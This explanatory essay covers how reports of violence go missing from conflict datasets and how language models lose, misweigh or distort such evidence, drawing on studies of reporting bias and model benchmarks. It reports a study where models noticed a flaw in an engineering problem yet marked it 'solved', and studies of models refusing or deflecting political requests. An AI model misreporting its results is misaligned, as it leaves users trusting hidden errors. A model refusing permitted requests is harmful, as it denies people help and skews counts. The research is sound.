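The models behaved more erratically on real documents. Min and colleagues took lists of titles from the proceedings of language-technology conferences and asked whether a phrase appeared in them. The model saw either the full lists for two collections, the full list for only one of them, or a selection of titles from both. Given the rule, Qwen answered "unknown" every time, even when it had both full lists. Gemma, given the same rule and lists, answered "no" almost every time. With step-by-step reasoning, Haiku answered correctly every time it had both full lists and 98% of the time when it had one, but only 28% of the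 time when it had a selection from both.

They also used drug labels, whose opening Highlights section carries a notice that it does not contain all the information needed to use the drug. With that notice and step-by-step reasoning, all three models got between 85% and 100% right on the Highlights. An analyst can apply this by writing next to each source what it covers, in plain words, so that the model doesn't have to infer it. That works only if the analyst knows the coverage, and neither this remedy nor the error rates have been tested here on the strongest models of late 2026.

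### Recognising a selection effect

A model may also need to recognise that the way cases entered a record has created a false pattern. Statisticians call one common form Berkson's paradox. Suppose 10,000 people live in a town, and two unrelated diseases each affect 10% of them. Then 900 people have only disease A, 900 have only disease B, and 100 have both. If the hospital admits everyone with either disease and nobody else, it has 1,900 patients. Among the 1,000 patients with A, 10% also have B. All 900 patients without A have B, because otherwise they wouldn't be in hospital. A researcher with only the hospital's files might conclude that A protects people from B.

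The same thing can happen in a press archive that includes only incidents that took place near the capital or killed many people. All the distant incidents in the archive are deadly, so violence seems deadlier far from the capital even if it is equally deadly everywhere.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, included Berkson's paradox among the 15 statistical traps in their benchmark, CausalPitfalls. For each trap they built five datasets of more than 500 cases and wrote five versions of the question, with hints ranging from strong to none. To get a full score on Berkson's paradox, a model had to identify how selection had produced the pattern, state the assumption that the two conditions are independent, propose a valid correction and conclude that there was no real association. GPT-4o marked the answers. On a sample from the group of traps that includes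 Berkson's paradox, its scores differed from those of three statistics students by an average of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The ten models averaged 11% on this trap when they answered directly from the data, and 17% when they could write code and interpret its output. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 36% without code and 48% with it. The others were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x22B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. All ten date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

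The effect of the hints is more likely to last. Across all 15 traps, o4-mini scored 61% without code when the question contained the strongest hints and 18% when it contained none. It could do much of the analysis once the question pointed to the trap, but it rarely looked for the trap without a hint, which a user who doesn't suspect a selection effect won't give.

### Telling the user

Stronger models do much better when a contradiction is in plain view, but some of them then fail to report it clearly. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved*, gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems, each in a valid version and a version made physically impossible by changing one value or assumption. In one impossible version, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down. The loads must lift the beam's left end,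 but a gauge reading in the problem shows that end moving down. The prompt did not warn that problems might be flawed, but every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". A reply counted as a rejection if it used "cannot solve" or withheld the answer.

GPT-6-Astra, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol each rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Opus 4.8 rejected 7, Sonnet 5 rejected 3 and Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Haiku 4.5 mostly failed to detect the flaw because it didn't check the suspicious value. On 14 of the 30 problems, Sonnet 5 instead made an error of judgement, running a check that should have exposed the flaw but drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

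Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject a flawed problem in a total of 12 replies. The model stated the flaw in all 12, but in 11 it then solved a corrected version of the problem and marked the original "solved". Fable 5.1, for example, pointed out that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the rest of the beam problem, set the reading aside and returned a full solution. A program that reads only the status would miss the warning, and in five of the 11 replies the correction appeared only in the prose, outside the structured part of the answer that software would normally use. AI raters, not engineers, classified these replies, though numerical checks confirmed that the answers fitted a corrected problem.

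A crisis alert that takes only a number from a model's reply could lose a warning in the same way. Suppose the model writes that its total of 60 deaths excludes two provinces under blackout. If the alert has a field for the total but none for the warning, its readers will see only the total.

Yang and Wang then retested four of the models, replacing the "cannot solve" option in the status field with "flawed" and asking for the type of defect and a reason. Rejections rose from 12 to 30 for Opus 5, from 9 to 30 for Opus 4.8, and from 27 to 30 for Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet 5 went from none to 15 on the 16 problems with results under both formats. However, three of the four models solved fewer of the valid problems with the new field. Opus 4.8 fell from 24 to 19 out of 30 and Sonnet 5.5 from 29 to 25. Opus 4.8 had stated the flaw in only 8 of the 23 impossible problems it originally failed to reject,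 so the new field may have led it to check more carefully as well as to report what it found.

The retest also showed how unstable a single score can be. Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 problems in three earlier runs, but it rejected only 12 when Yang and Wang repeated the original prompt about a day later. They could not tell whether the company had changed the model or whether the model's results vary that much.

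GPT-5.5 was tested in both this study and TrustDABench. It rejected 28 of the 30 impossible mechanics problems, but no model earned even 2% of the marks on TrustDABench's tables with contradictory values or headings. The mechanics problems are a few lines long, and models had to choose a status in every reply. The tables averaged more than 1,500 rows, and a contradiction could be anywhere in them. A large set of incident reports is far more like the tables than the mechanics problems, so a model that catches every flaw in a short text may still miss most of those in an archive.

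Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, examined whether agents leave out warnings because they cannot spot a hazard or because nothing prompts them to look for one. Their benchmark, DiscRun-Bench, has ten groups of data-preparation tasks, with sources such as river-flow records, a loan registry and food inspections. The hazards include partial coverage that is not noted in the file, and survivorship bias, as when a list of the companies now in a stock index omits those that have dropped out. The benchmark scores agents separately on getting the data right and on warning the user.

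On the tasks whose prompts named a hazard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 70%, Claude Haiku 4.5 57%, GPT-4o-mini 9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite none. Chen and Arifuzzaman then had Haiku follow a fixed routine. It wrote a short plan listing the goals, the likely input files and the topics to cover, then did the task, checked the result and retried if necessary. The share of hazards that Haiku warned about rose from 74% to 90%, above the 85% that the larger Sonnet 4.6 reached without the routine. When the prompt didn't name the hazard, the share rose from 57% to 74%.

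The planning step accounted for more than half of the gain in Haiku's overall task score, and most of the rest came from more tolerant handling of badly formatted answers. Checking and retrying afterwards contributed only 6%. Haiku's failure to warn was therefore partly due to what its instructions led it to consider, and planning at the start recovered many of the missing warnings. However, the measure counts only the hazards an agent caught, so it does not penalise unnecessary warnings, and a program detected the warnings by searching for keywords. The routine did not help the two weakest models. Flash-Lite gave up after about two steps without the routine, and wandered without making good use of the plan with it. GPT-4o-mini ran out of room for the text it had collected before it could submit a proper answer.

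## How reports of violence go missing

To judge a gap in the evidence, a model or an analyst needs some idea of how it arose. Suppose militiamen shoot a shopkeeper at a checkpoint outside a small town one night. For the death to appear in a conflict dataset, somebody has to see the shooting or find the body, then reach a reporter or a human rights group and dare to talk. An editor has to think the story worth publishing, and censors must not block it. The people who compile the dataset then have to decide that the killing meets their criteria.

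The invented figures below compare the shooting with the bombing of a crowded market. Each percentage is the chance that a report gets past one stage, given that it got past the earlier ones.

| Stage | One man shot at night | Market bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody sees it or finds the body | 70% | 99% |
| Word can reach a reporter | 60% | 95% |
| Neither fear nor a censor stops the story | 50% | 90% |
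| An editor publishes it | 50% | 95% |
| The dataset's rules admit it | 90% | 100% |
| Reporting probability | 9% | 80% |

The reporting probability is the product of the five chances. No stage stops more than half the reports of such shootings, but only about one in eleven gets through all five. Repairing a single stage doesn't help much. If everyone near the checkpoint had a working phone, raising the 60% to 100%, the reporting probability would be only 16%.

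### Witnesses and the people they tell

Price and Ball call the difference between the two columns event size bias. They compared four lists of people killed in the Syrian governorate of Tartus. All four peak in May 2013, the month of an alleged massacre in the town of Banias. Three of them contain few deaths before or after, so the massacre looks like an isolated event in a quiet province. The fourth, from the Violations Documentation Centre, shows killings rising month after month for a year beforehand. An aid agency with only the other three lists might have sent staff to Tartus believing it was fairly safe. Every list had many names that the others lacked, so Price and Ball don't conclude that the Centre's list is the correct one.

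An earlier study by Carpenter and colleagues matched Iraq Body Count, which indexes media and other reports of violent deaths, against the US military's own log of incidents in Iraq. Price and Ball report that 94.1% of events with at least 20 dead probably appeared in both, compared with 17.4% of killings with a single victim. At least one of the two records must miss many small killings, though the match rates alone don't show which. Price and Ball also counted the sources for each event in Iraq Body Count. Nearly a third of the single killings had only one source and almost none had three or more, while larger events usually had several. Since so many small killings were reported by only one source, many others probably went unreported.

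The record of violence also depends on whom the witnesses tell. *Views to a Kill* (Davenport and Ball, 2002) compared newspapers, human rights documents and eyewitness interviews as records of state terror in Guatemala. According to the summary in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026), the newspapers concentrated on the towns, because rural killings were expensive to cover, interested their readers less and were sensitive to state censorship. Human rights groups stressed events with many victims, and they often learned of them late and only where they had local contacts. The interviews, conducted afterwards, came mostly from the countryside. Someone asking whether the Guatemalan state killed mainly in towns or in villages could get either answer, depending on which source they used.

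### Mobile phones and violence in Africa

Researchers have studied the second stage, getting word out, unusually closely because of a dispute about mobile phones. Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, divided Africa into 10,674 squares, each about 55 km across. They checked which squares had phone coverage in 2007 and which had deadly organised violence in 2008, as recorded by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a research group that tracks conflict deaths worldwide. The probability of violence was about 1% in a typical square without coverage and about half a percentage point higher with coverage. The gap reached three points in models that allowed for differences between countries. These models took account of population, income, terrain, earlier conflict and distance from the capital.

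Pierskalla and Hollenbach argued that phones help rebels fight because commanders can use them to coordinate scattered groups and monitor fighters who would otherwise let others take the risks. They also discussed contrary evidence from Iraq, where Shapiro and Weidmann had found fewer successful insurgent attacks as the network spread, and thought that surveillance and tip-offs from residents were the reason.

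Phones also help people report violence. If attacks are equally common everywhere, but a square with an attack has a 60% chance of entering the dataset if it has phone coverage and a 40% chance if it doesn't, recorded violence will be 50% more common in the covered squares. That is as large as the smaller of the effects above. Pierskalla and Hollenbach considered this and thought it unlikely to explain their result. UCDP draws on local newspapers and radio as well as international news, and they counted only whether a square had any deadly event, which is easier to get right than the exact number. The phone effect was also weaker far from capitals, where they expected reporters to depend on phones most.

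Weidmann (2015), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, tested the reporting explanation in Afghanistan, where a military dataset contained almost all insurgent attacks. Weidmann identified which of these attacks had appeared in the international news. Attacks in areas with phone coverage were more likely to appear. Phone coverage seemed to increase violence among the attacks in the news, but it had no effect in the military data. This is the strongest evidence in the dispute, because the comparison doesn't rely on a guess about the missing attacks. It shows that differences in reporting alone can make phone coverage appear to increase violence. It doesn't settle whether this happened in Africa, because Weidmann tested international news and UCDP uses a wider range of sources.

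Weidmann had no such record for Africa, so he used the severity of attacks instead. An attack that kills 20 people will probably make the news with or without phones, so if the phone effect comes from reporting, it should shrink as attacks get deadlier. Weidmann re-estimated the effect on groups of African events, from the least to the most deadly, and found that it did shrink. Weidmann (2016) concluded that this pattern was consistent with reporting bias causing much of the original result.

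Hollenbach and Pierskalla replied in *A re-assessment of reporting bias in event-based violence data* (2017). UCDP gives each event a low, a best and a high estimate of deaths, and the supplementary appendix shows that the result of the severity test depends on which estimate is used to sort the events. The phone effect fades with severity when events are sorted by the high estimate, as Weidmann found, but not when they are sorted by the best estimate. Most events were small, so many are tied. For 2008, the best estimate gives 161 events no deaths and 164 events one death, and the high estimate gives 189 events one death and 136 events two. Under either estimate, 325 events fall into two groups and can't be ranked within them. Breaking the ties at random 250 times did not remove the disagreement between the two estimates. When Hollenbach and Pierskalla followed the same squares over three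 years, the effect held steady or grew with severity under both estimates, which counts against the reporting explanation.

They also simulated the missing events by adding fake attacks to squares that had neither coverage nor recorded violence, until the real records made up 95% of the total, then 90%, and so on down to 75%. At each step they re-estimated the phone effect about 1,000 times. In the comparison of squares within a single year, the estimate stayed above zero in 99.9% of runs with a fifth of the events missing. In the three-year comparison, it stayed above zero in 93% of runs with a fifth missing and in 86% with a quarter missing.

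How many events are missing depends on the gap in reporting between squares with and without coverage. Hollenbach and Pierskalla used a gap of about seven percentage points, taken from Weidmann's results for Afghanistan. If UCDP records 57% of attacks with coverage and 50% without, the records from uncovered squares contain 88% of the events that would have been recorded with coverage. If the figures are 28% and 21%, they contain 75%. The same gap therefore removes a larger share of events where reporting is already poor, and Hollenbach and Pierskalla accept that reporting as poor as Afghanistan's could undermine some of their models.

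The simulation tests only whether the effect is above zero, so an effect a tenth of the original size would pass. The claim that phones raise the probability of violence by half or more is therefore still open to doubt. The results also depend on where the fake attacks go. The share was 86% when Hollenbach and Pierskalla placed them in squares that resemble the ones with recorded violence, but 66% when they scattered them completely at random. Real unreported attacks need not follow either pattern. On the evidence from both sides, phone coverage may well have increased violence in Africa, but UCDP's records alone can't show by how much.

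### Fear, censors and editors

When people don't report violence because they are afraid, the gap leaves less evidence than one caused by a missing phone mast. Price and Ball describe a killing at night after which the perpetrators hide the body and the family is too afraid to report it. The death appears on no list, so an analyst can't tell from the lists that it happened.

Censorship is nearly as hard to observe, and researchers have mostly measured it indirectly, by comparing countries with freer and less free media. *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024) reviews two such studies. Drakos and Gofas examined terrorist incidents from 1985 to 1999 and found that autocracies largely under-reported them. Baum and Zhukov compared incidents in the Libyan revolution with international newspaper coverage. Newspapers in non-democracies ignored the government's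 atrocities and over-reported those of the rebels, and newspapers in democracies did the reverse. An archive drawn only from democratic newspapers would therefore have been biased too. Neither study can distinguish censorship from self-censorship by editors. The pressure also delays the reports that do get out. Razakason and colleagues found longer delays in ACLED's data for events in more restrictive countries.

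Governments sometimes report killings they committed. In *Strategic Reporting*, Gibilisco and Steinberg model a government that loses support by admitting to civilian deaths but may admit to them anyway because an NGO could investigate. An official death toll therefore depends partly on whether anyone else could check it.

Editors drop stories even when nobody pressures them to. Vesco and colleagues cite Weidmann's finding that international news covered only 28.5% of the deadly attacks that insurgents launched in Afghanistan in 2008. That figure reflects losses at every stage up to publication, in a war that involved troops from many of the countries whose media were covering it. Price and Ball add that editors favour prominent victims as well as large events, and that they tire of long wars. As coverage falls, a steady rate of killing can look like a decline.

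For *The problem of the missing dead*, Dawkins (2020) spent 40 hours interviewing 32 of the journalists, aid workers and human rights advocates whose reports supply ACLED and UCDP with their data on South Sudan. Journalists and investigators chose stories and incidents that fitted the international view of what the war was about. Agencies sent monitors to the places and kinds of violence that matched their strategic priorities. Dawkins calls the result a self-fulfilling narrative bias. If outsiders regard a war as ethnic, for example, monitors look for ethnic killings, so the data contain mostly ethnic killings, which confirms the outsiders' view.

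This is harder to correct than poor phone coverage. An analyst who knows that remote districts report less at least knows the direction of the error. Dawkins found biases that varied in both size and direction, so no single multiplier would correct the data. For the most volatile conflicts, Dawkins suggests that newswire data may not support any single figure for the violence.

### What the datasets admit

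Suppose a report of the shopkeeper's death has reached UCDP. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) defines an event as an incident in which an organised actor used armed force and at least one person died as a direct result, at a specific place and date. The organised actor can be a government, a named group, or an unnamed group with a clear pattern of fighting another. If nobody knows who the gunmen were, the death may not qualify. The death must also belong to a conflict that reached 25 deaths in at least one calendar year.

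The definition is more flexible about place and date than its wording suggests. The "date" can cover a longer period if the sources don't give the day, and the "place" can be a whole region, so UCDP can enter a death toll for a city over several weeks as a single "summary" event. According to its guide to the Sudan figures, ACLED counts deaths only when a source reports them as the immediate result of a specific incident, and each death must belong to an event in the dataset. When sources disagree about a toll, ACLED uses the lower number.

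These rules make little difference when reporters describe a war one attack at a time, but they made a very large difference in Sudan in 2025. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that had been fighting the army since April 2023, captured the city of El-Fasher in Darfur in October after an 18-month siege. *Sudan's Death Toll in 2025 Could Be As High As 100,000* (allAfrica, 2026), by Vesco and four colleagues, compares the counts that followed. The table also includes the UN figure from the Associated Press' *At least 6,000 killed over 3 days during RSF attack* (2026).

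| Source | Place and period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| ACLED | Sudan, 2025 | about 19,000 |
| UCDP, attacks on civilians | Sudan, 2025 | at least 60,000 |
| UCDP, fighting between the army and armed groups | Sudan, 2025 | more than 10,000 |
| Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab | El-Fasher, late October to end of December | at least 60,000 |
| United Nations | El-Fasher, just over three days in late October | more than 6,000 |

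ACLED's general explanation for its low Sudan figures is that higher ones include deaths from hunger and lack of medical care. That cannot account for this gap, because ACLED and UCDP both set out to count direct deaths from violence. Most of the gap comes from UCDP's best figure for El-Fasher, which it adopted from a Yale lab's estimate based on survivors' reports, satellite images and other evidence. The killing there consisted of many smaller incidents that nobody dated, so ACLED had no events under which to record most of the deaths.

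Without the El-Fasher estimate, UCDP's total for Sudan would be somewhere above 10,000, probably lower than ACLED's 19,000, so UCDP doesn't simply count more generously. The UN figure covers a few days and the Yale figure covers two months, so the two don't contradict each other.

The rule about incidents makes the deaths missing not at random. A market bombing is easy to date because it happens once, in front of a crowd. When soldiers kill people in houses and on roads for weeks while the network is down, survivors may know that thousands died but not who died where on which day. As the killing gets worse, people can describe fewer incidents separately, and an incident-based count leaves out a larger share of the dead.

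ACLED does make exceptions. From April to November 2023, the RSF and allied militias killed large numbers of Massalit civilians in and around El Geneina, also in Darfur. ACLED's *5 September 2024 Update* (2024) describes how its staff counted the 2,600 deaths that Human Rights Watch reported there. The dataset already included 765 of them. Staff tied another 1,112 to specific incidents and spread the remaining 723 over 34 clashes and attacks already coded for the period, a method ACLED calls "fatality splitting". It added the deaths more than a year after most of the killing. It did not add an estimate of 10,000 to 15,000 deaths in El Geneina, which a UN panel of experts had cited from intelligence sources, because it could not verify the total or link it to events.

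Spreading deaths in this way fills in the total, but a map of the 34 incidents will partly reflect how ACLED allocated the deaths. Gohdes and Price (2012), in *First Things First*, found the same problem on a much larger scale in the PRIO Battle Deaths Dataset, which covers wars since 1946. Each entry covers one conflict in one year, and for 53.7% of entries there was no toll specific to that year. For Cambodia's civil war, the dataset divides a best estimate of 48,800 deaths from 1980 to 1986 by seven, giving about 7,000 a year. A model that reads those seven rows will find the war equally intense every year.

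UCDP's summary event avoids inventing detail, but it makes the worldwide total depend heavily on one estimate. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) announced about 76,500 deaths worldwide in 2025 from one-sided violence, meaning deliberate attacks on civilians by governments or organised groups. That was an increase of more than 400% on 2024 and the highest total since 1994. If UCDP classed all 60,000 El-Fasher deaths this way, they make up 78% of the total. Without them the total would be about 16,500, close to the 2024 figure of at most about 15,300. Sudanese media, NGOs and UN agencies reported independently on the massacres, so there is good reason to believe the toll was very high, but the size of the worldwide increase still depends on how accurate the Yale estimate is. To reflect this uncertainty, UCDP also gives a high estimate of 75,000 and a low one far below 60,000.

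Those warnings are in separate columns from the death toll. Each UCDP event has a start date, an end date and a code for how precisely the location is known. A program that reads only the start date, the coordinates and the best estimate would place the El-Fasher deaths on a single day at a single point. Most of those deaths are missing from ACLED's file, so a program that reads only that file would miss them.

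## Evidence that language models lack or discard

Even when a witness reports an event, an editor publishes the story and a dataset includes it, the report may have no effect on a language model's answer to an analyst. The model's training text may contain little about the country. The newspaper that printed the story may block the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Or the report may be in the model's input but be given no weight. These losses affect some places and people more than others, so a model's account of a war can be more lopsided than the records behind it.

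### Forecasting where news is thin

In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) roughly estimates how much text a model could have seen about a conflict by counting English-language news articles per conflict event recorded by ACLED in 22 countries between January 2020 and February 2026. Myanmar had about 0.29 articles per event and Israel 63.9, a 224-fold gap. The true gap is probably larger, because ACLED also misses more events where there are few reporters. But a high ratio doesn't mean that journalists covered a country's own violence well. Poland ranks among the four most covered countries because of the war in neighboring Ukraine.

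Nemkova then asked two models from 2024, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, whether conflict deaths in a country would exceed 130% of their recent level in a particular 30-day period. The test had 30 cases per country. In the seven least covered countries, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases, and deaths rose that much in 53. In the four most covered countries, GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases and missed five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Newer models may well do better.

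For comparison, Nemkova fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to eleven features of the recent past, such as total deaths and whether deaths had risen in the last two weeks. The features did not include country names. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are high only if a method catches most escalations with few false alarms.

| Method | Least covered | Middle | Most covered | All 660 cases |
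|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "yes" | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |

Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into types instead of forecasting, and attributes this to thin coverage in their training text. The regression did about equally well regardless of coverage, so poorly covered countries don't seem harder to forecast.

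But the design doesn't separate the effect of thin coverage from that of lacking current information. The regression had the latest death tolls, while the models had only a country and a date. A forecaster who is given only "Somalia" and a month has no reason to change the answer from one month to the next, and the constant answer with the best F1 score is "yes". Llama's results in the least covered countries are what such a forecaster would produce, and they match the regression's score there. Llama also predicted escalation in all 30 cases for Ukraine, for Palestine and for Israel, the most covered country. Its answers seem to follow a country's reputation for war more closely than the volume of news. GPT-4o's zero is based on only five escalations, four of them in Iran, and its "no" was right in the other 115 cases.

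Nemkova also gave the models ACLED's event counts for three months. Llama's overall score fell to 0.252 and GPT-4o's to 0.168. However, those months came before the period the regression used, and the counts were of events, not deaths. A cleaner test would be to give a model the regression's eleven numbers twice, once with the country's name and once without. If the name made forecasts worse for Myanmar but not for Ukraine, thin coverage would be a much better explanation.

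The correct answers in this test also came from ACLED. If an army cuts the network and kills more people than the month before, ACLED's count may fall, and a model that predicted the escalation would be marked wrong.

### Place names and invented damage

Naming a well-known place can cause the opposite error. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, tested 27 models that can interpret images, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The models judged whether satellite or aerial pictures from 43 disasters showed damaged buildings. Half the pictures dated from before the disaster and showed only intact buildings. The researchers tested each picture and question with and without a sentence that named a place but did not mention a disaster.

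| Place named before the question | Damage reported in intact scenes | Damage reported in damaged scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The place shown, which had a well-known disaster | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| A place with no well-known disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% |

Suppose an aid agency has 100 intact and 100 damaged scenes from each of two towns, one famous for an earthquake and one little known. At these rates, the models would report damage in about 85 scenes from the famous town and 57 from the little-known one, so the famous town would seem to need about 50% more help. The models also miss damage more often in the little-known town. By the odds rule, a "no damage" answer there only halves the odds that the buildings are damaged, while in the famous town it cuts them by more than two thirds.

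In another task, the models had one rescue team to send to either an intact site or a damaged one. They chose the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when it had the disaster's place name and the damaged site had the obscure name than when the names were swapped.

Several results suggest that the models drew on training text about past disasters. Adding the disaster's date to the place name raised the false alarm rate to 21.6%. The effect was larger for disasters a model had more information about, and two models with public training data had more information about disasters mentioned more often in that data. When open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) were given the place and date of a recent disaster they didn't recognise, false alarms did not rise. These results are stronger evidence than Nemkova's that uneven training text distorts answers, because the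 picture stayed the same while the name changed.

Leaving out the place name doesn't solve the problem, since models also guess locations. Shown pictures of undamaged homes in countries without recent major conflict, open-weight models reported damage in 19.3% of cases when they placed the scene in a conflict-affected country and 6.9% when they didn't. When they wrongly placed a scene in a conflict-affected country, they chose Ukraine 58% of the time.

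Telling the models to rely only on what the image showed cut the increase in false alarms caused by the place and date from 14.5 points to 3.3, but it also lowered detection of real damage by 21.3 points. When the prompt gave the true share of damaged buildings, the place and date still raised false alarms by 6.6 points.

### Who writes the text

A large amount of text about a place is less useful if most of it comes from one side. Governments usually publish their news for free, while independent publishers increasingly restrict access to theirs. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined the files in which websites tell automated programs what they may collect. It found that 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. These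 files are requests that a crawler can ignore, and a site that disallows one crawler may allow others, so the figures don't show exactly what AI companies lack.

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted pages by state-funded or state-run media from large collections of web text used to train language models, and separated editorially independent outlets such as the BBC from controlled ones such as Russia's RT. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Their share rose in 2016 because the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. It rose sharply again from late 2024, mainly because independent publishers opted out of crawling and their pages were lost.

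Part of the rise depends on how outlets are classified. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and those ratings moved the US government's broadcasters, including Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, into the controlled group. Under the 2022 ratings, the share still rose from 33% to 82%. State media of both kinds made up about 0.2% of all English pages in 2025, so they may have little effect on most English answers. They matter more in languages with little other text, supplying 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian.

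Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested whether state-controlled media in training data changes a model's answers. They first searched the Chinese part of a public training dataset for long passages that matched news scripted or selected by the Chinese state. About 1.64% of the documents matched, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites would leave most of the copied text in place.

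Next, they trained an open-weight model, Llama 2 13B, on additional Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese more favourably to the government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. Ordinary state-controlled news on similar topics had a weaker effect, so the scripted wording mattered as well as the subject. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

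Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked the models the same questions in Chinese and English. Human raters judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answers more favourable to the Chinese government than its English ones 75% of the time. The team also compared 37 countries whose main language is spoken largely within their borders. Where the press was less free, models tended to give more pro-government answers in the local language than in English. The team repeated the main tests of commercial models on newer ones and found the same pattern. Countries with different levels of press freedom also differ in many other ways, so the 37-country comparison alone can't show what caused the pattern, but the training experiment supports the idea that state media influences models' answers.

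That experiment added state-written text to a model but did not remove critical reports, so it measured the effect of propaganda more directly than the effect of censorship. The raters judged tone, not facts such as death tolls. Analysts can still use differences between languages as a quick check. If a model describes a crackdown differently in Persian and English, they have reason to look for the sources behind each answer, though neither answer is necessarily neutral.

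A model that searches for documents before answering can acquire the same bias during the search. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about who owns 251 disputed territories. Reading a country's state media moved the models' answers toward that country's claims. Pooling state media from all the claimants made answers more consistent between languages, but the answers agreed less often with Wikipedia, their standard of accuracy. The four models were old, the newest from 2024, and Wikipedia is a debatable standard for who owns a disputed territory.

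### Questions that models refuse

Censorship also affects which questions a model will answer. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked models developed in China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the think tank CEIAS, gives the refusal rates as 30% to 60% for the Chinese models and 0% to 3% for the Western ones. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so general differences in quality can't fully explain it.

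To check whether models were simply cautious about politics in any country, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave them the same political requests with the setting changed to China, a foreign democracy or an imaginary place. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. These models were also more likely to refuse requests that could help people organise than requests that only criticised the government, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government. This resembles earlier findings that Chinese censors often leave criticism online but remove posts that could bring people together. Liu and colleagues don't claim to know whether regulation, training data or the developers' own choices produced the pattern.

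Refusals can bias a count when software discards them. Suppose an analyst has a model sort 1,000 protest reports from each of two countries, and the model refuses 300 from one and 20 from the other. If the program keeps only the completed answers, the first country will appear to have had fewer protests. If the model refuses reports of large gatherings most often, the count will also miss the largest protests. The analyst should log each refusal and pass the report to another model or a person. Refusals are easy to log, but Liu and colleagues found that non-compliance in Chinese shifted toward deflection, in which a model replies without dealing with the request. A program that checks only for refusals would count those replies as answers.

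### Reports sorted into the wrong category

A model that accepts every report can still misclassify some kinds more often than others. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) had models sort ACLED's descriptions of events in Nigeria and Cameroon into categories such as battles, protests and violence against civilians. They used four small open-weight models, far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and two models they had trained further on African conflict data.

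For Cameroon, the small model Gemma labelled 62 of 339 battles as violence against civilians and never labelled violence against civilians as a battle. Those errors alone would raise the number of attacks on civilians from the 362 in ACLED's data to 424, making armed groups look more brutal. For Nigeria, Mistral was 22.5 percentage points less likely to recognise real violence against civilians when the state committed it than when another group did. An analyst using Mistral to count such attacks would therefore underestimate the share committed by the army and police, even with a complete set of reports.

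Muki and Owolabi also report that models applied the label "violence against civilians" to state actors much less often overall. Even for one of their specially trained models, the gap in Nigeria was 31 points. But that model classified 97% of Nigerian events correctly, so most of its gap must come from real differences in what ACLED recorded. The gap in how often models recognised real attacks is better evidence of bias.

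The wording of a report also affected how models categorized it. Adding "unprovoked" to Nigerian reports changed the label 21% of the time, compared with 4% for neutral edits. Adding "violating human rights" to reports from Cameroon changed it 67% of the time (four of six cases). The specially trained models changed their labels much less often. Governments and rebels choose words that justify their actions, so a model whose labels depend on wording can carry their framing into the data. Asking the model for its reasons may not help, because Mistral gave a new explanation for 81% of its changed labels but cited the added words in only 8%.

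### Reports given no weight

The clearest measurement of discarded evidence comes from *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026), which told models that a chip came from one of two urns. A share $p > 1/2$ of the chips in the red urn were red, and the same share of the chips in the blue urn were blue. The model saw one chip, and then another participant drew a chip from the same urn and reported its colour. Participants reported truthfully 80% of the time, but the models weren't told this. They had to estimate the participant's reliability as a number $q$ between 0 and 1.

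If the urn is red, a report of "red" can be a true report of a red chip or a false report of a blue one. Its probability is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. If the urn is blue, the probability is $(1-p)q + p(1-q)$. The report should therefore multiply the odds of the red urn by

$$\frac{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}{(1-p)q + p(1-q)}$$

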